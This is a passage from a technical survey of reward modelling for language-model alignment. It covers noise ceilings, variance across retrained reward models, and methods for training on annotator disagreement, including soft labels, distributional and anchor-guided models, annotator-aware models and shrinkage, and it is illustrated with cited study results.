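*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* applies the same idea to correlations. People's ratings of how authentic an image looks correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of its quality. Two of the study's six network types predicted authenticity moderately well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.56, but mainly by tracking quality.

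Subtracting the effect of length can also remove real differences in quality, because longer responses often contain more useful detail. A controlled test would pad some responses without adding content and ask annotators to compare them with the originals. If annotators prefer the padded versions, they are rewarding length itself.

Annotators may also have seen something missing from the reward model's input, such as an attached image, an earlier conversation or a recent news story. Their votes then agree for reasons absent from that input, and the ceiling is too high for any model that receives only that input. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* therefore limits its bound to models with the same kind of input and the same annotator population. New annotators who see exactly what the reward model receives would provide a fairer ceiling.

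### Variation between retrained models

A single reward model is also just one of many that training could have produced. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the scores for a given response had a typical variance of about 4 to 5. Much of that variance is harmless because it cancels when comparing two responses. The variance of the score difference between the accepted and rejected responses averaged 2.37 for chat, 1.56 for safety and 0.09 for reasoning.

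Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences are much more consistent for reasoning. Whether that is true depends on how much the scores of the responses being compared differ. If the scores of two reasoning responses typically differ by only 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 is enough to reverse many choices.

Variation between training runs lowers the score a developer can expect from any one model. In the study of image authenticity, it lowered the highest expected correlation for a single trained copy from 0.82 to between 0.74 and 0.78. The retention ratio still uses the higher ceiling, so this variation counts as a loss.

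Averaging the probabilities from several retrained models shows how much information is lost to variation between training runs. If each copy retains 0.12 bits and the average retains 0.15, that variation accounts for 0.03 bits. Agreement between copies is only weak evidence that they predict people's ratings well. In the authenticity study, predictions from copies of one network correlated with each other at 0.91 but with people's ratings at only 0.51.

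### An interval for the ratio

The numerator and denominator of the retention ratio are both estimates. Suppose the model in the worked example is tested on 1,000 pairs from the uniform dataset, with one vote per pair to test the model and two more to estimate the ceiling. A ratio of 0.63 then has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.9. With 10,000 pairs, the interval narrows to between 0.56 and 0.71.

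This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of items. To include the choice of annotators, one can draw both items and annotators at random with replacement, recalculate the ratio, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The numerator and denominator should come from the same draw because the same contested pairs affect both. If one person appears twice in a draw, their votes must not count as two people agreeing, since that would raise the ceiling. For a fixed panel, the annotators stay the same in every draw, and the usual ceiling estimate is only a lower bound.

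### Choosing the next test

With intervals for the score, the probe and the ceiling, the pattern of results suggests what to do next.

| Result | Most likely explanation | Other possibilities | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is at the ceiling | The model has retained what annotators share | The interval is too wide to reveal a loss, or a shared bias provides most of the bits | Collect more votes, and measure what the score adds to length |
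| The probe is at the ceiling but the score is below it | The readout loses information | The reward model's training labels came from other people or were majority votes | Retrain only the readout on individual votes, first as a linear layer and then as a small network |
| The probe and the score are both below the ceiling | The network loses information before the readout | The probe is too weak, the ceiling is too high, or annotators had more context | Train a stronger probe, then try the same probe on the original language model |
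| The score is above the estimated ceiling | The ceiling is too low, or test votes leaked into the training data | The same fixed panel provided the training and test votes | Remove overlapping data and estimate the ceiling again from fresh votes |

The hardest case to interpret is when both the probe and the score fall short of the ceiling. If the same probe recovers more information from the original language model than from the reward model, preference training probably made some information harder to use, and changing the training might preserve it. If the probe recovers little from either, a larger language model may help. If that fails too, checking the ceiling with new annotators would be worthwhile before spending more on the model.

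## Training on disagreement instead of averages

Once a reward model reaches the ceiling for models whose only input is the text, better training can't raise its score. A higher score would require information that the text doesn't contain, most obviously who is judging.

### How much the annotator's identity can add

Let X be the item (a prompt with two responses), A the annotator and Y the vote. The chain rule of information theory splits what the item and the annotator together reveal about the vote:

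I(Y; X, A) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; A given X).

I(Y; X) is the available information from the earlier sections. I(Y; A given X) is the most that an annotator-aware model can add. It equals the uncertainty about a vote given only the item, minus the uncertainty given both the item and the annotator.

In two invented datasets, annotators split evenly on every item, so the text provides 0 bits and the accuracy ceiling is 50%. In the first, two equally large groups have fixed, opposite views, such as always preferring the longer or the shorter response. An annotator's group predicts every vote with certainty, so identity provides 1 bit. In the second, everyone votes at random, so identity provides no information. If annotators in the first dataset followed their group's view only 90% of the time, identity would provide 0.53 bits. In the running example, identity adds 0.20 bits, raising the available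 information from 0.15 to 0.35 bits.

The vote counts on single items look the same in both datasets. But if each annotator judges many items, the groups show up because pairs of annotators nearly always agree or nearly always disagree. Taste that carries over between items is therefore detectable even if nobody judges the same item twice.

If developers shuffle which response they call A, an annotator's identity helps predict their vote only when combined with the text being judged. The model therefore has to learn which features of a response each annotator likes.

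The table lists the main ways to train on disagreement, with ceilings for the running example.

| Method | What it learns to predict | Data it needs | Ceiling for one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | The panel's majority | One label per pair, from several votes | 68%, 0.15 bits |
| Soft labels | The share of votes for each response | Individual votes | 68%, 0.15 bits |
| Distributional reward model | A spread of scores for each response | Individual votes, preferably with ratings or strengths of preference | 68%, 0.15 bits |
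| Annotator-aware model | Each annotator's vote | Individual votes with annotator identities, and enough votes from each person | 78%, 0.35 bits |

### Majority labels and soft labels

Training on majority labels with the usual loss exaggerates preferences. If 75% of the population prefers A, most members of a random panel of five will prefer A 90% of the time, so over many similar pairs the loss is lowest when the model predicts 90%. A preference of 60% becomes 68%, and one of 90% becomes 99%.

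The exaggeration keeps the pairs in the right order, so recalibrating the model on individual votes could undo it, given enough data and panels of equal size. Recalibration becomes impractical with very large panels, because every clear preference turns into a probability close to 1.

Choosing a single winner also hides ties. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the winner was the most widely accepted of three responses. Response A won on 57 of 107 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, but at least two of the three judges accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Much of the gap in wins could come from how the researchers broke ties. If judges had accepted responses at random, at the overall rate of 65%, and every tie had gone to the earliest letter, A, B and C would have won about 56, 31 and 19 prompts. Reporting average acceptance without naming a winner would have shown the ties.

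*Soft labels* keep the share of votes for each response. The loss is the ordinary loss averaged over individual votes, so across many similar pairs it is lowest when the model predicts the population's share. Even one vote per pair is enough in principle, because each vote is a random draw from the population. Soft labels don't raise any ceiling, but they let a model reach the ceiling measured in bits without recalibration. They can't show why people disagree, because opposed groups and general indifference both lead to equal scores for the two responses.

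Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained Bradley-Terry models built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and tested them on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. After training on MultiPref, the model with soft labels was right on 59.3% of pairs and the one with majority labels on 57.1%. The difference was larger for the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, which was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. After training on HelpSteer3, the accuracies were almost equal and both Brier scores were worse than 0.25, though soft labels still did better (0.267 against 0.285).

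Soft labels thus mostly improved the probabilities. The comparison may understate their value, because Fang and colleagues discarded every pair with exactly tied votes, which removed the most contested pairs from training. But keeping all the votes is not always enough. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way were still as confident about contested pairs as about the others.

### Flipping labels at random

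One argument for averaging is that reward models tolerate noisy labels well. Shen and colleagues tested this with four language models, ranging from 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and four preference datasets. Accuracy changed little until they had randomly flipped 30–40% of the labels.

Flipping 30% of votes turns a share p into 0.3 + 0.4p. A unanimous item becomes a 70/30 split and a 75/25 split becomes 60/40. The majority never changes, so a perfect model would make the same choices as before. But each vote carries much less information, falling from 1 bit to 0.12 on a unanimous item and from 0.19 to 0.03 on a 75/25 item. Every lead shrinks to 40% of its size, so estimating it with the same relative precision takes roughly six times as many votes.

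Shen and colleagues report accuracy as a share of its peak, which makes the losses look smaller than they are because guessing already gives 50%. With 30% of labels flipped, Llama2-7B kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. If the peak was 65%, the model ended up at 51%, hardly better than chance. On UltraFeedback, all four models kept at least 93% of their peak.

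Flipping labels even improved calibration on UltraFeedback, reducing the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes from 0.183 to 0.086. The models had probably been overconfident, and the flipped labels happened to pull their predictions towards 0.5.

Random flips resemble the coin-flipping dataset, where knowing the annotator doesn't help predict the label, so they don't test structured disagreement. If all the flips fell on pairs that differ mainly in length, the labels on those pairs would always be reversed, and more data would only reinforce the reversed preference. A large group of annotators who share an unusual taste could have this effect on the topics they judge most often. Robustness to random flips therefore supports averaging over occasion noise, but it is not evidence that averaging over different tastes is harmless.

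### Letting a language model estimate the disagreement

Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to supply the missing votes by having Llama-3 70B judge every training pair ten times. They converted these judgements into a margin, m, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split evenly. This is the lead d from the earlier sections, estimated from synthetic votes. The loss becomes

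−log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − m),

where σ is the logistic function. On a contested pair, this is the ordinary loss. On a unanimous pair, the chosen response needs a lead one point larger to get the same loss, so training pushes the scores of unanimous pairs further apart.

The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs of responses, 25 from each of six datasets. They had three annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response, then correlated the average estimate with the reward model's predictions. On the four datasets that the model had trained on, the margin raised the correlation only from 0.734 to 0.749. On the other two, the correlation rose from 0.377 to 0.488, mostly because of PRISM, where it rose from 0.472 to 0.658. It fell slightly on WebGPT and InstructGPT-J.

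With 25 pairs per dataset, these changes are too uncertain to show where margins help. The target is also three people's guesses about public opinion, not actual votes. Because the estimates range from everyone preferring A to everyone preferring B, a model can improve its correlation by picking the more popular response more often, without getting better at recognising contested pairs.

The method also assumes that repeated answers from one language model vary in the same way as answers from different people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption more directly in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They had language models predict the share of annotators who would choose each label in five datasets, which covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses (HelpSteer2). The models either stated a percentage or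 answered ten times, in which case the frequency of each answer was the prediction. Stated percentages were closer to the human shares in 92.5% of the comparisons on randomly selected items. Repeated sampling, the method that Padmakumar and colleagues used, was better only at predicting the majority label.

Ni and colleagues also compared models trained with human feedback to reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which had been trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code. The 60 set-ups they tested covered five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with and without worked examples. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models gave the more accurate shares in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the other models to reason step by step before answering helped in 70% of comparisons. The researchers read 40 cases and found that the reasoning models'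 answers usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way. Newer reasoning models may behave differently.

None of the models did well on preferences. On every divisive item in HelpSteer2, the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes, so always answering "50%" would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. The best set-up was off by 18 on average. Two much smaller networks, which Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human vote shares, were off by only 9 and 11. But on randomly selected items, their predictions of disagreement were almost unrelated to the actual disagreement, with correlations of 0.003 and 0.020. They may have learned to predict values near the middle for everything. The same kind of network reached a correlation of 0.554 on hate speech, so the evidence that human votes are valuable for training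 is stronger for hate speech than for preferences.

The best large model reached a correlation of 0.23 with the amount of disagreement in HelpSteer2. This correlation also has a noise ceiling. With five votes per item, a perfect model would reach 0.91 on the mixed dataset, where half the items are unanimous and half are evenly split. On the uniform dataset, every item splits 75 to 25, so there would be no differences in disagreement to predict.

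### Distributional reward models

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a version in which the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and each judgement draws the two responses' scores from independent bell curves. The probability of preferring A is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each observed choice.

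When a dataset has two responses per prompt, predicting a spread for each response adds no information about how votes split, because a Bradley-Terry model can already represent any split through the gap between the two scores. But the spread may show which of the two responses is divisive. A cautious developer could then rank responses by a low quantile instead of the mean, such as the 16th percentile, which is about one standard deviation below the mean. A response with mean 1 and spread 2 would score −1, below a response with mean 0.5 and spread 0.5, which would score 0.

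Zhang and colleagues changed the training method to use the strength of people's preferences. They count a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and above 1.5 as a significant one. The model learns to match the share of annotators in each category. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier to predict the distribution of the annotators' ratings.

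They built all the models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. Accuracy is measured against individual votes. The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more contested than a randomly chosen other pair, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
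|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, with strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier for ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional models were about as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models, as expected for models with the same ceiling. They were better at finding diverging pairs, but not by enough to be reliable. Their score of 0.615, with a margin of error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07, means that they still rank a diverging pair below an ordinary one 38.5% of the time.

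The version trained only on choices was surprisingly inaccurate. It could have imitated a Bradley-Terry model closely by giving every response the same spread, so the problem was probably in the training rather than the formula. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a similar model was about as accurate as Bradley-Terry.

Training on ratings has a different weakness, because differences in how severely annotators rate can look like disagreement about which response is better. Suppose half the annotators rate two responses 5 and 4, and the other half rate them 2 and 1. Every annotator prefers the first response. But a model that learns each response's ratings separately, and treats them as independent, would give the first response only a 75% chance of scoring higher.

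*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed set of ratings. To find the probability that the chosen response wins, it multiplies the probability of each rating for that response by the probability that the rejected response gets a lower one, then adds the products. These probabilities can represent a response that half of people love and half hate, which a bell curve can't. But the usual training labels don't encourage this. The paper's analysis shows that the loss pushes chosen responses towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom. With one label per pair, the loss is lowest when the two distributions don't overlap, so they show no disagreement over which response is better. The paper reports higher average accuracy than earlier reward models on four benchmarks, but accuracy doesn't measure whether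 the predicted spreads match people's disagreement.

### Fixing the mean and spread with anchor labels

Choices between responses alone can't determine the mean and spread. If A has mean 2, B has mean 1 and both have a spread of 1, the formula gives a probability of Φ(1/√2), or 76%, that A is chosen over B. Multiplying everything by ten gives means of 20 and 10 and spreads of 10, but the probability is still 76% because the factor of ten cancels. Adding the same constant to both means also leaves the probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove this in general.

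A convention such as setting the average spread to 1 would not solve the problem. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the factor could be different for every prompt without changing any prediction. A spread of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another would then not show which prompt is more divisive.

Fang and colleagues repair this with *anchor labels*, which record whether a response exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a judgement of the response exceeds the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the matching values on the standard normal scale, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

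spread = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = τ₁ + spread × z₁.

For example, if the thresholds are at 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements exceed the low one while 50% exceed the high one, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the spread are both 1. If only 69% exceed the low threshold and 50% still exceed the high one, z₁ is 0.5, so the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. The two percentages determine both the mean and the spread separately for each response.

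The training loss is the soft-label loss plus a weighted anchor loss. Fang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about smoothness, the estimated means and spreads approach the true ones as the data grow, at a rate that depends on the size of the smaller of the two datasets. The strength categories in Zhang and colleagues' method also fix the scale, since multiplying the scores by ten would turn ties into significant preferences. These categories come from human judgements, but the judgements determine only the spread of the difference between two responses' scores.

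The simulation in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* supports the mathematics. Fang and colleagues represented prompts and responses as random lists of ten numbers, chose the true mean and spread for each response, and generated 10,000 training pairs with several votes each (five according to one description and ten according to another). They also drew the anchor labels from the true distributions. On average over 20 runs, the model with anchors recovered both the means and the spreads, while models trained only on preferences didn't. It outperformed the same model without anchors even with 40% of the anchor labels corrupted.

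Most real datasets lack anchor labels. Fang and colleagues got them from either Skywork, an existing reward model, or two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table shows accuracies for the 3-billion-parameter models using anchor labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
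|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Anchors raised accuracy considerably on RewardBench but very little on PPE-P, and the plain Bradley-Terry model with soft labels did better on PPE-P after training on MultiPref. The RewardBench gains may have little to do with disagreement, because the anchors bring in knowledge from stronger models (Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench), which none of the baselines had. A fairer test would train a Bradley-Terry model on the same scores.

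The source of the anchors also changes what the spread means. In the simulation, anchor labels vary in the same way as people's judgements. On real data, one automatic judge gives each response one score, so these labels contain no disagreement between people. A large spread could mean only that the reward model can't predict how that judge would classify the response. One could check this by comparing the predicted spreads with held-out human votes.

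Fang and colleagues tested the cautious ranking by quantiles. They had a small language model write up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, then used each reward model to pick the best one. Picking by a lower quantile gave better results, which suggests that the spread contains useful information. But another reward model, UltraRM-13B, scored the chosen responses, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer people would dislike them.

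### Annotator-aware models

An annotator-aware model has the usual loss, −log P(observed choice), but calculates the probability separately for each annotator. There are several ways to bring in the annotator:

- **Separate outputs.** Annotators share most of the network, but each has their own final layer. This requires many votes from each person and can't predict the votes of someone new.
- **Jury learning.** Gordon and colleagues proposed this in 2022. A model predicts how individual annotators would judge an item, and the developer decides which kinds of people sit on the jury and combines their predicted votes. This makes the choice of whose views count explicit.
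- **Personalised reward models.** The model infers a short list of numbers that describes a user, for example from a few earlier choices, and uses it together with the text to calculate the score.

A few votes can be enough if people fall into groups that the model already knows. For the two opposed groups whose members follow their group's view 90% of the time, a model can predict a new annotator's next vote with 82% accuracy after one vote and 88% after three, close to the ceiling of 90%. But if someone's tastes differ unpredictably from one response to the next, their earlier votes don't help predict their votes on new items. A retest would still count such tastes as stable, so the personal ceiling of 78% in the running example can be higher than any model could reach on new items.

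There is little evidence from real people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) report in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that a personalised method by Poddar and colleagues outperformed existing approaches by 10–25%. But Zhang and colleagues point out that this work, like other early research on personalised and distributional reward models, simulated the disagreement. The researchers decided which features users cared about and how common each taste was. Knowing the user helps by design in such a simulation, so the result shows that the method can find tastes that exist, but doesn't measure how much real disagreement comes from them.

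A convincing test would train two versions of the same reward model on real votes, one with annotator identities and one without, and compare their log loss on unseen votes. The difference estimates how many bits the annotator's identity adds, provided that the version without identities is equally well trained. If randomly reassigning the identities in training gives the same improvement, the improvement doesn't come from knowing who voted. The result also depends on which votes are unseen. Votes by known annotators on familiar items are the easiest to predict. Votes on new items test whether annotators' tastes carry over, and votes by new annotators test how quickly the model can learn their tastes.

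### Minority views and the risk of preserving noise

The main argument for averaging is that it recovers the shared component from relatively few votes. Every vote helps estimate the same score, whereas an annotator-aware model has to divide the votes between people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept at least 120,000 judgements from more than 6,400 annotators, or roughly 19 per person. The total is plenty for estimating a common score, but 19 judgements are not much for learning one person's preferences.

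The argument for modelling disagreement is that an average can consistently overrule the same people. If 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, a system that picks the response with the higher average score always gives the minority the answer they like less. Soft labels alone don't prevent this, because even if the reward model correctly predicts the 70/30 split, the system still picks the short answer. To serve the minority, the system has to act on the disagreement, for example by adapting to the user or asking what they want.

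Zhang and colleagues used their disagreement classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses. On 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, and the judge always favoured compliance. Developers whose model refuses such requests on principle could exclude these prompts or score them separately. Without a random sample for comparison, though, it is unclear how much better than chance the classifier was at finding such prompts.

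Critics reply that a model of disagreement may preserve noise, since some answers don't reflect stable preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev provide some support for this. They had the same 33 annotators judge the same 720 items in two ways, by rating each response and by choosing between two. Disagreement about an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with disagreement about it in the other. Two judges per item are too few to measure disagreement precisely, but the correlation should have been much higher if the annotators' preferences were stable across formats. A reward model trained on disagreement in one format may therefore learn patterns that don't appear in another.

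In the running example, mistaking noise for taste can make predictions worse. Suppose that an annotator's taste consists entirely of how much they like long answers, and that the model already predicts the shared component perfectly. Ignoring the taste leaves an error variance of 0.30. Estimating it from one rating of a long answer, taken at face value, leaves an error variance of 0.40, all from occasion noise. With five ratings, this falls to 0.08. But if annotators had no stable tastes and all 0.70 of the variance were noise, estimates from five ratings would add an error variance of 0.14, while ignoring the annotator would add none.

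Statisticians limit this risk with *shrinkage*, which moves each person's estimate towards the average. The best multiplier for the estimate is the variance of taste divided by the total variance of the estimate. In the example, the multiplier is 0.43 (0.30/0.70) after one rating and 0.79 after five. The errors fall to 0.17 and 0.06, so even a single rating is better than none. If repeated judgements show no stable taste, the multiplier is 0 and the model gives everyone the same score.
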